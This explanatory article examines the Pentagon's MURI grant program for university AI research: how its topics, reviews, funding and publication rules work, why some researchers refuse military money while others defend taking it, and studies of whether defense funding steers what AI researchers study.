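# Military funding of university AI research: the debate over the Pentagon's MURI grants

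## What is MURI, and how does it pay for university AI research?

The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) is a US Department of Defense (DoD) program that gives teams of academics grants for basic research, some of it on artificial intelligence. Critics argue that the grants draw researchers into weapons development and skew what universities study. Defenders answer that the grants fund open science, and that research on making AI reliable also makes it safer.

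The program dates from 1985. The Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Office and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research run it together. They use MURI for problems that need several disciplines, and also give grants to single investigators. A related program buys laboratory equipment for universities. The same offices have opened its next round in the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Department of War (DoW) Defense University Research Instrumentation* notice. The Department of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War.

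Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026) carried DoD's announcement of its latest MURI awards in October 2026. DoD credited the program with advances in solid-acid fuel cells, nanoscale X-ray imaging, and self-assembled materials that led to microcontact printing, a way of stamping very fine patterns onto a surface. It also credited MURI with contributions to military capabilities, though the advances it named could equally count as successes for a civilian science agency.

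### Basic research, applied research and DARPA

DoD divides its research budget by how close the work is to a product. The department's financial rules describe basic research (category 6.1) as study aimed at fundamental knowledge, "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Applied research (category 6.2) is work toward useful materials, devices, systems or methods, including the design of prototypes. MURI's money comes from the basic research budget, so the three offices consider only proposals for basic research. This and the program's other rules appear in the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program*, the joint notice for that year's competition. A university that wins a grant must send DoD progress reports, but it doesn't have to deliver software, prototypes or other hardware.

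The financial rules also limit basic research to fields "related to long-term national security needs". A project can therefore count as basic research even if DoD is interested in it for military reasons, which is why some critics find the label "basic" misleading.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is a separate DoD funder whose programs often have stated military uses, but it and MURI sometimes support similar research. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a DARPA grant, shared with New York University, for "fundamental research benchmarks" on large language models, the kind of AI that writes human-like text. The benchmarks concern robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working correctly when its inputs are disturbed, unfamiliar or chosen by an opponent. One of the 2026 MURI topics largely overlaps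 with this work. Still, because the two funders work differently, a finding about DARPA money is only indirect evidence about MURI.

A technology has dual use when it can serve both civilian and military ends. One 2026 MURI topic is machines that can learn skilled physical work. The officials behind it mention repairing a dock or an aircraft hangar at a remote military site, and a robot that can do that could presumably work on a civilian building site too. None of the 2026 topics calls for building an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Critics worry about what others may later make from the results.

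### From topic to grant

A MURI competition begins with topic chiefs, the DoD officials who each write a research topic and lead the review of proposals for it. For fiscal 2026 they wrote 22 topics, which the offices published in March 2025 in a solicitation, a public notice of what a funder will pay for and how it will judge proposals. A topic typically runs a page or two and includes some scientific background, an objective, suggested lines of research and a limit on team size. The Office of Naval Research and its partners describe the topics as a frame of reference that should not restrict a team's approach. DoD officials thus choose the questions but give academics wide freedom over methods.

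Only US universities that grant degrees in science or engineering may apply, including DoD's own institutions of higher education. Companies, foreign organizations and DoD laboratories may collaborate, but they cannot receive MURI money, even through a university. A partner that needs funds can attach a separate proposal, which DoD may support from another budget.

The offices strongly recommended, but did not require, that teams send a white paper of at most four pages by 2 May 2025. A white paper outlines the research, the team and the cost, and must describe the "Potential impact on DoD capabilities". The topic chief reads it, alone or with a panel, and encourages or discourages a full proposal. Sometimes the chief also suggests that a team change its members.

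Full proposals were due on 5 September 2025, with up to 25 pages for the technical part, including a passage on future relevance to DoD. Reviewers judge them on seven criteria:

- the scientific and technical merit of the research
- its potential to advance fundamental understanding of the topic
- "Potential DoD relevance and contribution to the DoD mission"
- the qualifications and availability of the investigators
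- the adequacy of facilities and equipment
- the impact of the team's dealings with related organizations, in particular DoD laboratories, industry and others that do defense research
- whether the costs are realistic

The offices do not assign weights to these criteria. Reviewers must consider military relevance, but an outsider cannot tell how much a weak case for it would hurt a scientifically excellent proposal.

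Only government staff choose which proposals to fund. The topic chief and other government scientists evaluate the science, and business staff check the costs. Outside experts may advise them after signing non-disclosure and conflict-of-interest statements. The panel's findings go to senior DoD officials, who recommend which proposals to fund. A panel may also recommend paying for only part of a proposal, in which case the lead investigator and the government agree on the changes before the award.

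DoD stays involved once the work starts. The offices attribute the program's success to "close management of the MURI projects by Service Program Officers", the officials who oversee the grants, and to the research guidance those officers give. Officers and researchers typically meet in person twice a year for a day-long project review, and they hold further reviews by video or telephone. There is also generally a larger program meeting once a year, lasting two or three days. This involvement is somewhat at odds with the legal form of the award, because the notice defines a grant, for Army applicants, as an arrangement in which the government does not expect substantial involvement in the work. The Army can instead use a cooperative agreement, which assumes such involvement.

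How much the guidance changes a project probably varies by officer. The officers have some leverage because a five-year MURI grant is a three-year grant with a two-year option that DoD can decline. DoD may also ask reviewers from universities, industry and government to assess ongoing work, and it decides which projects continue partly based on their findings.

### Who may publish, and who may take part

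Defenders who call MURI open science rely mainly on its publication rule. DoD promises not to restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified "contracted fundamental research" unless a law, regulation or executive order requires it. This category covers everything DoD pays for from its basic research budget, and applied research that a university does on its own campus. MURI funds only unclassified basic research, so its grants fall within the rule. DoD may restrict some applied research that would probably reveal the performance of critical military systems, but the parties must write the restriction into the contract or grant.

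Applicants must still follow export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology and can apply even when a researcher shares technical data with a foreign colleague inside the United States. A team's data plan may also state that certain data cannot be made public for national security reasons. But DoD posts the abstract of every project it funds on a public website.

The promise covers results, but DoD is much stricter about people. After reviewers pick a proposal on its merits, officials examine the lead investigator and every other researcher with a substantive role. They check each person's biography, funding and outside positions for links to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. If they find a risk, the university can negotiate steps to reduce it. DoD may refuse the award if the university will not or cannot take those steps, and the university may challenge the refusal.

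DoD will not make an award if it finds that the university hosts a Confucius Institute, a cultural institute with Chinese government funding, or that a researcher is taking part in what US law calls a malign foreign talent recruitment program. A university that learns of such a link after the award must tell DoD within five business days, and DoD may end the grant. DoD says it does not collect information on race or national origin for these reviews, but a scientist with long-standing Chinese collaborations still faces questions that a colleague without them does not.

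### The money

The offices expected to spend about $170 million over five years on the fiscal 2026 competition. A typical grant pays up to $1.5 million a year for five years. The listing in the Army Research Office's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2025) caps the total at $7.5 million, with $4.5 million for the first three years and $3 million for the optional two. The $170 million would cover between 22 and 23 grants of that size, or about one per topic.

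Many topics limit a team to six faculty members, and in a team of that size each member's share of the grant is about $250,000 a year. That share pays for graduate students, equipment, travel and university overhead. It is enough to sustain a research group for five years, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of training a large AI model.

Five of the 22 topics are centrally about AI:

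| Topic | Office | Team limit | Yearly share per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Ethical Constructs and Adaptive Learning Systems | Air Force | 6 faculty | $250,000 |
| 10. Ontology Engineering for Machine Learning | Army | 6 faculty | $250,000 |
| 14. Evaluation and Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI | Navy | 6 or 7 investigators | $214,000 to $250,000 |
| 15. Brain-inspired Large Neural Models for Intelligent Robots | Navy | 6 faculty | $250,000 |
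| 21. Continuous Improvement and Assessment to Achieve Autonomous Skilled Performance | Navy | 8 faculty | $187,500 |

Topics 2 and 14 deal with ethics and testing, which defenders of the program tend to cite. The other three aim to make machines more capable. Under topic 10, researchers would develop a shared system of concepts that lets sensors, models and people exchange information, even when their data take different forms. Under topic 15, they would draw on the architecture of the brain to build robots that carry out long tasks by sight and touch, and that can work out why a step failed and try another way. Under topic 21, they would study how skilled adults do physical work and use the findings to build models for autonomous systems. Sample problems for topic 21 include assembling structures from many kinds of parts, loading awkward cargo and "aggressive vehicle maneuvering".

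The count depends somewhat on what qualifies as AI research. Topic 13 concerns optical devices that can do some of the work of classifying images, and several topics in chemistry and atmospheric science use machine learning as a tool. The remaining topics are mostly in physics, materials and earth science, and one is on signaling in fungal networks.

If the Pentagon funded one full grant for each of the five AI topics, the grants would total $7.5 million a year and support 32 or 33 senior researchers. Grants last five years, so several annual rounds overlap and the total at any moment would be larger. It would still be a small part of American AI research, so the claim that military money steers the whole field would need evidence from well beyond MURI.

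The offices planned to notify the winners in January 2026 and start the grants on 1 May, but DoD did not announce the awards until 29 October. Applicants hear their results by email, so the winning teams may have known earlier. Newsroom America reported that reviewers considered 451 white papers and 74 full proposals and chose 20 teams from 57 institutions. That is one award for roughly every 23 white papers and every three or four full proposals.

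The 20 awards totaled $150 million, about $20 million less than the estimate, and averaged the full $7.5 million each. There were 22 topics, so at least two received nothing. The totals do not show whether any of the five AI topics went unfunded, so the list is evidence of DoD's interest in AI but only a rough guide to the AI research it funded.

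## Why do some AI researchers refuse military money, and what do others answer?

The usual argument for turning down military grants is based on dual use. For example, a researcher with a DoD grant finds a general method, such as a better way for a robot to learn the layout of a building, and publishes it, as MURI's rules allow. Engineers in an applied DoD program or at a contractor read the paper and adapt the method to military data and hardware. The method ends up in a weapon that the researcher never meant to build and may never hear about.

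Rohde argues in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (2026) that security agencies have long paid for academic work that looks unrelated to weapons because they expect to use it one day. During the Cold War, the University of Michigan ran the Willow Run Laboratories, a largely classified military research site. The university took $250,000 from a combat surveillance contract there and offered it to its faculty for basic research. Some recipients worked on theories of turbulence.

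The later steps are harder to document. Steve Potter, a neuroscientist in Atlanta who built a robot controlled by rat neurons, gave an example in *Make Robots Not War*, a set of interviews in The Village Voice from around 2003. His father had worked on side-looking radar at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. "At the time they said, 'We're going to use this to map Venus,'" Potter recalled. They did, and the military later used the radar to steer cruise missiles.

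AI research may now need little further work before it can be used in weapons. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods for self-driving cars and image recognition already let a tracked vehicle maneuver, find enemy troops and fire on them. Engineers still have to fit the parts together, but the skills for that are not scarce.

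Neither example involves a MURI grant. But MURI applicants would find it hard to claim that a military use of their work surprised them, because they have to argue for its military relevance when they apply.

### Benjamin Kuipers

The American computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers has refused military money since the late 1970s. He was already a conscientious objector, and after college he had worked for two years in Harvard's psychology department as an alternative to military service. The University of Michigan's profile *Benjamin Kuipers* gives the main facts of his case.

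Kuipers's 1977 doctoral thesis at MIT was a computer model of the cognitive map, the knowledge of space that people use to find their way around. The model represented this knowledge in several forms, including procedures for following a route, a network of places joined by paths, and small local maps. He then spent 1977–78 as a postdoctoral researcher on a DARPA grant. He found that interest in his work came mainly from military agencies that wanted to build intelligent cruise missiles, which also have to find their way across country. He decided he did not want his life's work to contribute to war.

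The decision led him to stop working on cognitive maps for a while. He told The Village Voice that the only agency willing to fund the maps wanted them for missiles, so he switched to AI in medicine. With Jerome Kassirer, an expert on kidney disease, he studied how doctors reason with rough values such as "high" or "increasing". That work led to QSIM, an algorithm that works out how a physical system could behave when its exact values are unknown. Two of his papers from this period were among the 25 most cited in the first fifty volumes of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He returned to maps in the late 1980s, this time for robots, and later chaired the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin.

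Kuipers also refused military money because he had watched colleagues go down what he called a "slippery slope". The first project is fine, but when it comes up for renewal, the program officer offers to fund the same work if the proposal uses a military example. At the next renewal, money for pure research is short, but the lab can get funding if it works on applications the military needs. The researcher then starts visiting commanders regularly. After a decade or two, he said, "you have become a different person".

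This is one man's account of his colleagues, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. A team that moved on to applications would also need money from a DoD program other than MURI.

Kuipers refuses military money because he thinks of refusal as a public statement, and "[a] testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful," as he told Trinity News, a student newspaper. Anyone can understand a flat rule, but if he accepted grants for harmless projects, people would have to examine each one to work out where he stood. He does not condemn people who take the money, and he acknowledges that DoD agencies support a good deal of research that is "valuable and virtuous".

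Part of his message is that a computer scientist can succeed without military funding. His career proves that this is possible, but it is weaker evidence of how likely it is, because university websites don't profile researchers who refused military funding and then ran out of money.

### What does refusal change?

One objection to refusing military money is that DoD can read a published paper whoever paid for it, so Potter's refusal does not stop it from using his. In *Why I took military funding*, the AI researcher Bryson (2016) recalled an argument with a friend who asked how anyone could do work that might affect where a bomb falls. Bryson replied that all of her code was already free online: "I may already be affecting who gets bombed." The friend said angrily that she herself studied the evolution of language because nobody could use it for good or ill. Bryson was then writing a proposal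 to the Air Force Office of Scientific Research centered on her own work on the evolution of language.

How much damage the objection does depends on why someone refuses.

Refusing a military grant does little to prevent harm. The result is public either way, and another team will usually take the grant, since MURI turns down most of the full proposals it receives. A single professor is also less able than a government to hold the technology back, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that even governments could not stop autonomous weapons by restricting AI research, because the code and expertise have already spread around the world. The chips these weapons need are ordinary too. The drone maker Shield AI listed a computing requirement for its V-Bat that was about 1/48 of the level at which US export controls began.

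Refusal can still prevent some harm if the researcher declines the money and also withholds the work. Kuipers did this when he switched from research on cognitive maps to medicine, at least until he began publishing on robot maps. Refusal could also prevent harm if so many people refused that a project could not find staff.

The objection has much less force against researchers who want to avoid complicity, because their concern is their own part in the outcome. Potter said he didn't want the military to have "any credit for something I have accomplished". He kept a note on his bulletin board, adapted from the philosopher John Passmore, about a choice that MURI applicants face directly. It said that a scientist who takes money from a body like the Office of Naval Research is cheating if he knows the work will be useless to it, and must take responsibility for the outcome if he knows it will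 be useful.

However, responsibility is a burden only if the outcome is bad. As an undergraduate, the physicist and Nobel laureate Douglas Osheroff worked on an Air Force project that observed the center of the Milky Way in infrared. He knew the Air Force wanted a picture of the background sky so it could pick out incoming missiles, and he thought the work was good for both science and defense. The complicity argument therefore depends on a judgment about the particular military. Kuipers and Potter are pacifists, but researchers can refuse military money without being pacifists. *Why I do not accept funding from the armed forces*, an essay on the website of Colorado State University's statistics department, accepts that the country may need a military but objects to what the US military has done, including torture and the killing of children by drones. Someone who refuses on those grounds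 could take the money if the military's conduct changed.

The objection does little to weaken refusal as a signal, because Kuipers's testimony is just as clear if DoD reads his papers. But a signal works only if people act on it, and there is little evidence that they did. When The Village Voice asked the Nobel laureates Richard Roberts and Steven Weinberg about people who refuse military money, Roberts could not think of one offhand. Weinberg remembered many from the Vietnam War but knew of nobody who still refused.

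### Between refusal and acceptance

Bryson took the Air Force money to build computer models of cultural variation, and thought that planners who understood culture better might have avoided mistakes that killed many Afghans and Iraqis. Some years earlier, Bryson had taken a job in England largely to avoid seeking money for battlefield robotics, which by Bryson's account was all that the US was funding in that branch of AI in 2000–2002. Bryson did not believe that taking people out of warfare made the world safer. Judging each project separately allows distinctions that Kuipers's rule excludes, but it relies on researchers to judge honestly when their own funding is at stake.

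Science for Peace reports that some recipients say taking military money leaves less for weapons. This argument is unconvincing for MURI, because a grant that one team turns down would most likely go to another team rather than to a weapons program.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would leave more of the decision to universities. They fear that autonomous weapons will harm AI research as well as peace. They argue that once militaries depend on machine learning, governments will limit what researchers publish, where they travel and whom they work with, as they once did in nuclear physics. They cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who led China's rocket program after the US expelled him early in the Cold War.

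The Pentagon has since imposed some restrictions of this kind. In October 2026 it told 30 universities to examine their links with institutions abroad or risk losing federal money. Institutions cut research ties in response, as Peck reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). This fits the forecast of less international collaboration but does not show that autonomous weapons caused the cuts.

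Simmons-Edler and colleagues say they are not asking universities to give up military funding. They see no major threat to academic freedom in defense-funded research that has only diffuse military benefits or no connection to combat technology. They want universities to handle military money as many already handle industry money, with ethics training, administrative oversight and clear rules about which projects are acceptable.

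Most of the 2026 MURI topics would probably pass such a review. But the usual checks are designed to detect bias, because universities watch industry money largely out of concern that a sponsor may want a particular finding. With military money, the main worry is how an honest finding will be used, and reviewers would need to ask different questions to assess that.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) argue in *The implicated scientist* that AI researchers are "implicated subjects", the scholar Michael Rothberg's term for people who contribute to or benefit from a harmful system without controlling it or doing the harm directly. They insist that the term assigns no blame. They apply it to AI researchers because military agencies have shaped the field since its early years and researchers gain money and status from it. Their argument draws partly on Widder, Gururaja and Suchman's study of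 DoD grant notices.

They urge researchers to refuse military funding when possible and seek money from civilian agencies, foundations, professional societies or crowdfunding instead. They ask those who cannot avoid it to examine how their work serves military aims and consider ways to "sabotage" those aims through collective action. They expect more of tenured professors than of students, who have less power and more to lose.

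On this view, researchers who refuse military money are still complicit, because those with civilian funding remain part of the field. This is consistent with published work being open to all, and it explains why Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia emphasize unions, campaigns and protest so heavily. But the category is so broad that it does little to distinguish a grant on fungal networks from one on targeting. The advice to sabotage would also be hard to reconcile with the terms of a grant the researcher had signed.

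Civilian funding is not wholly separate from the military either. An official of the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of US computer science, told The Cipher Brief that real-world uses from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies can help "inform and shape" some of the research the foundation supports.

Collective refusal has worked at least once, on a narrow demand. In 2018 AI researchers from 30 countries signed an open letter protesting a new center for joint academic and military research at KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university. They threatened to stop working with the university. KAIST's president soon promised that it would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the researchers called off the boycott. The promise left KAIST free to do other military research. A researcher who turns down a MURI grant also has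 much less leverage than the signatories, who were withholding collaboration that KAIST could not easily replace.

### The case for taking part

Many supporters of military funding believe that defending a country is a duty, or at least a good thing to do. Kim, a Cornell engineering student, points out in the April 2026 article *In Defense of Defense* that American defense companies also arm Ukraine, Poland, South Korea and Taiwan, democracies that face authoritarian aggressors. Kim argues that strong defenses deter invasions and that precise weapons kill fewer civilians than carpet bombing. Kim also accuses protesters of being selective, since they rarely object to banks or technology companies that profit from war. The article is mostly about jobs with defense contractors, but its argument would also apply to grants.

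Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that even if the precision of autonomous weapons reduces the deaths in each war, total deaths could still rise. The weapons also spare the attacker's soldiers, which makes it easier to win public support for a war at home, so there may be more wars. If each war killed half as many people but there were three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the prediction of more wars rests on political reasoning and historical comparison. The researchers concede that if an aggressive power built autonomous forces that nothing else could counter, other countries might need such weapons for deterrence.

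The war in Ukraine has given the duty argument more weight. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in 1987, partly because the US military paid for much of his research, according to his colleague Yoshua Bengio in The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023). Refusing military money was difficult then because DoD funded most American AI research, as The San Juan Daily Star noted. Hinton later campaigned for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In June 2026 he told NBC News that military AI was "more complicated than I used to think", as Çıtak reported in *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI’s role in warfare after Ukraine conflict* (2026). "Ukraine is surviving because of drones," he said in the same interview, as quoted by TechBriefly (2026). These remarks mark a notable shift in his views, although he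 was talking about a country under attack using AI and did not endorse Pentagon grants.

Gregory Allen, who had led a study of AI for the US intelligence agencies, made a different argument in CNAS's *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), first published in *Nature*. Google had just decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, in which the military used AI to classify images from drone footage. About 4,000 of its 85,000 employees had signed a petition against such work. Allen wrote that withdrawals like this "create a great moral hazard". He argued that armed forces will adopt AI whatever researchers do, so if researchers with scruples leave, people without scruples will do the work. He also argued that armed forces will need talented researchers to help them stay within ethical lines.

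The argument is strongest for people working on systems the military is about to use. A MURI team is usually years away from that and has no say over deployment. Researchers can also advise the military without taking its money or building autonomous weapons. When more than 2,400 researchers pledged not to build such weapons, Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about them, thought that opting out was not enough. He urged AI experts to explain their concerns to officers and policymakers (Knight, 2018).

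Allen's argument also depends on DoD being willing to listen, and recent evidence on that is mixed at best. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Black, 2026) describes documents, obtained by The Intercept through a lawsuit, that show the Pentagon asked OpenAI for an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI is a company and not a university, but the request suggests that the military sometimes wants fewer limits from its suppliers. Allen could reply that a supplier has to be involved before it can refuse.

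A researcher who took military money described a related problem in Breaking Defense (2025). The researcher's team studied how predictions about AI influence defense policy, aiming to keep DoD's use of AI in line with broader national security goals. DoD ended three of the team's projects, including an Army-funded one on AI policy, and told the team that the work "no longer effectuates the program's goals or agency priorities". The work was close to the kind of influence Allen had in mind, but it depended on DoD's continued support. The researcher still defends DoD funding of science.

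### What do AI professionals think?

Public arguments tend to come from people with strong views. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of a wider sample of AI professionals, conducted for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The survey team used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at US companies in six metropolitan areas, emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020, and received 160 responses.

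Of the 140 people who described their feelings about working on DoD-funded AI projects, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative. When asked to give the best reason for doing such work in their own words, about 65% mentioned doing good, often for their country, and 40% mentioned research and funding opportunities. The most common reason against it, given by 59%, was fear of doing harm. Just under half of those who chose from a list of benefits picked the ability to influence DoD, so Allen's argument has some appeal within the industry.

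People's willingness depended heavily on the type of project. Aiken and colleagues asked each person about one of five imaginary DoD contracts. Of the 21 people offered a contract to use AI to predict extreme weather for US disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of the 19 offered a contract for headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle. These groups were small, but the overall gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant. A majority of respondents also said they would be more willing if the money was for basic research only, which is the kind MURI funds.

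The survey is weak evidence about academics because everyone in it worked in industry, and professors who depend on grants may think differently. Only 4% of those invited replied. The respondents resembled the wider group in location, type of work and size of employer, but Aiken and colleagues could not tell whether their attitudes were also similar, and they called the results a first step. The survey also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Of those who were already positive, 40% said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do DoD work, compared with 9% of those who were negative. If that pattern still holds, the war may have mainly deepened the existing division.

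## Does military money change what AI researchers study?

Critics also argue that military money changes what academics study, even when the work is unrelated to weapons. This can happen without the funder giving orders. Some researchers may adjust their projects to qualify for a grant. Others may win grants without changing anything because they already work on what the funder wants, but the field still shifts toward their topics because the money lets them hire students whom unsuccessful applicants can't afford.

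Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, looked for signs of this influence in DoD's solicitations, including MURI's. They started with 46,175 notices that US agencies had posted on the government's grants website between late 2007 and late 2023. Of these, 9,292 came from DoD, and the researchers kept the 7,187 that were PDFs.

That is far too many to read closely, so they used software to find the documents worth reading. A search engine let them search by keyword, date and agency. A clustering program grouped notices whose titles differed by only a few characters, which were usually for the same program in different years. They also built a topic model to divide passages into 40 themes, using a statistical method that sorts text by the words that tend to occur together.

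They then followed three recurring programs that DoD classes as basic research: MURI; the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which supports individual professors; and the Minerva Research Initiative, which funds social science.

### What the solicitations ask for

Widder and colleagues argue that "basic" is a misleading name for much of this research. The 2024 notice for the Bush fellowship invites "blue sky" ideas but also lists training students "for the defense workforce" among its aims. The Army Research Office also presented a call to historically Black colleges as basic research, while suggesting that laser sensing could support "field artillery targeting".

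These examples come from other DoD programs, but MURI reviewers must also weigh a proposal's relevance to DoD. Widder and colleagues conclude that applicants learn to think about research problems as DoD does, because doing so improves their chances of funding. This is plausible, although a solicitation that shows what officials wanted is not evidence of how applicants thought.

"Basic Research, Lethal Effects: Military AI Research Funding as Enlistment" describes a pattern in the MURI topics that it calls the "one small problem" caveat. Officials affirm a method's promise, note that it fails under realistic conditions, and ask for research to fix the failure.

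| MURI call | Method | The problem officials raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Game theory | It describes "emotionless geniuses" and not "average people with emotions" |
| 2015 | Game theory | It assumes a "stable world/environment" |
| 2020 | Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks | It is "easily defeated by minute perturbations" |
| 2021 | Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error | Its success at chess and Go may not carry over to "problems of practical interest" |

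Almost any call for research could follow this pattern, since funders pay for work on unsolved problems. Any steering would come from which problems officials choose. The 2011 topic asked for ways of "modeling deception", which has an obvious use against an enemy, but a maker of self-driving cars would also want a vision system that small disturbances cannot defeat.

The favored methods changed over the years. In the late 2000s, many MURI topics drew on control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system such as an aircraft on course. Network science and big data replaced it around 2012, and by the end of the period AI had become the most prominent approach across the three programs. Widder and colleagues call each of these a "durable frame", a way of posing problems that lasts for years and that new proposals are more or less obliged to mention.

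Even the Bush fellowship's neuroscience topic came to be framed around AI. In 2016 officials wanted research to help soldiers cope with sleep deprivation and too much data, and to help people recover from brain injuries. In later calls they mostly wanted brain research that would inspire new kinds of AI, and they wanted brain-machine interfaces to connect soldiers with AI systems rather than to help the injured.

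DoD was wary of deep learning at first. In calls for proposals from 2017 and 2018, officials complained of its "crippling fragility" and implied that it needed too much data to be useful for controlling military systems. Several calls ruled out deep learning altogether. Academic AI researchers had already taken it up with enthusiasm, so for a while DoD was offering money to people who wanted to try something else. From about 2020, officials treated the spread of AI as inevitable but still listed its flaws.

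Widder and colleagues also read a selection of DARPA calls, drawn from 101 search results dated 2010 to 2023. DARPA officials were much more open about military uses. In 2010 they asked for a camera that unmanned ground vehicles could use to recognize actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint. In 2019 they sought technologies that would give US forces "increased lethality".

A year before the camera program, DoD sought MURI proposals for machine vision modeled on that of primates. Widder and colleagues think basic and applied research are loosely connected in this way. The similarity between the MURI topic and the camera program suggests that different parts of DoD shared an interest, but Widder and colleagues did not trace any MURI result into a DARPA program.

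### What the solicitations cannot show

Widder and colleagues describe their analysis as "indicative" and do not claim to have surveyed all the documents. They read calls for proposals rather than awards, and they acknowledge that studying the research DoD funded would add depth. A team could win a grant under the primate vision topic and do much the same work it would have done with other money.

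They also didn't compare these calls with ones from the National Science Foundation or private foundations, so it is unclear which of these habits are peculiar to the military. Their choice of passages depended on judgment, and they openly criticize military funding. They credit Carnegie Mellon University's "enthusiastic institutional support for the military" with inspiring much of the paper. Gururaja acknowledges that military funding supports part of his work.

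"Basic Research, Lethal Effects" argues that military money steers AI research, but the biggest difficulty for that argument is the paper's own conclusion that the relationship is one of "mutual enlistment". In its account, DoD draws academics toward military problems, and academics shape what DoD asks for. Techniques tended to appear in DoD's calls for proposals after they had become prominent in research. In revisions of a 2013 Minerva call, for example, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm popular at the time.

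If officials follow academic fashion, a growing number of AI topics partly reflects what researchers were already doing, so it doesn't prove that DoD pushed them into AI. DoD may still have strengthened the trend or made it last longer. In 2024, ten years after researchers introduced generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks that train against each other), one MURI topic focused entirely on them. Solicitations alone are not enough to distinguish DoD's influence on researchers from their influence on DoD.

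### "Painting projects blue"

Historical records can show both what military funders requested and how researchers responded to the money. Rohde, a historian at the University of Michigan, wrote her August 2026 brief to challenge the university's plan for a computing facility with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Much of the brief concerns Willow Run, Michigan's Cold War military site.

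In the 1950s a committee of science and engineering professors could not "agree on any basic justification" for the university's part in the site's weapons research. It considered cutting the connection but decided the money was too good to give up. Instead, it recommended closer ties with the faculty, which led to the basic research grants from the combat surveillance contract.

Psychologists and psychiatrists who studied motivation, stress and group problem-solving redescribed their research in terms of surveillance systems. The site's overseers explained that people who handle surveillance data are often overloaded. Philosophers reworked their theories of logic to fit the contract. Defense funders saw this so often that they had a name for it, "painting projects blue".

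It is harder to tell whether the research itself changed. Rohde quotes the historian Paul Edwards, who describes grant writing as often "a kind of make-believe". If a psychologist would have run the same stress experiment without the grant, then only a few paragraphs of a proposal changed, and DoD paid for ordinary psychology. Rohde's account of the philosophers suggests a deeper change, because they reworked their theories and not just their descriptions of them. But for both groups Rohde relies on a 1957 letter to the university's engineering research council. Finding out whether the research changed would require comparing what these professors published before and after they took the money.

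Relabeling projects as relevant to the military can also change a field, even if the projects themselves stay the same, because some are easier to relabel than others. Physics is Rohde's main example. In 1949 DoD and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons program, supplied 96% of federal research money for the physical sciences on US campuses. By the mid-1960s three-quarters of new physics PhDs specialized in nuclear or solid-state physics, the two areas that security agencies funded most generously. Some physicists dismissed speculative work on cosmology and quantum theory as not "real physics".

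This is fairly strong evidence that a dominant funder can change a discipline, although the electronics industry also wanted solid-state physicists. It is weaker evidence about MURI, whose AI grants are a small share of the field's funding. AI researchers can also seek money from technology companies, an option most physicists in 1949 lacked. But Rohde points out that recent cuts at the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health put more pressure on researchers to fit their questions to whatever funding remains. DoD could therefore gain influence without spending more.

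Michigan also tried a civilian alternative, starting the Michigan Memorial-Phoenix Project in 1948 to study peaceful uses of atomic energy. By 1955 alumni, charities and companies had given it more than $7.4 million. The project favored studies unlikely to have military uses, and its results included the bubble chamber, a Nobel Prize-winning device for detecting subatomic particles. Rohde offers the project as proof that important research does not need military backing. But its civilian donors also steered science, which suggests that critics of MURI object more to the direction in which military money steers research than to funders having that influence.

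### Benchmarks and patience

A funder can change how researchers work without changing their topics. Widder and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gururaja, Widder and three others, *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. It is about natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. By their account, DoD moved from "patient" funding to a culture of benchmarks, standard tests that score rival systems on the same task. They say this meaningfully affected the field's course and culture.

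Benchmarks help researchers see which methods work and help a funder tell whether it is getting anything for its money. But they give a student less reason to pursue an odd idea that lowers the score at first. The shift is usually associated with DARPA, and MURI does not ask for working systems, so the study is better evidence that DoD's way of funding matters than that MURI has had the same effect. The study also shares two authors with *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, so the two are not fully independent.

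Defenders of military funding can point to its support for neural network research. In the early 1980s most AI researchers wrote programs that followed explicit rules, and few expected much from neural networks. DoD helped fund Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart, who worked on neural networks anyway. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* on back-propagation, the method researchers still use to train these networks. They thanked the Office of Naval Research, which helps run MURI, for its support.

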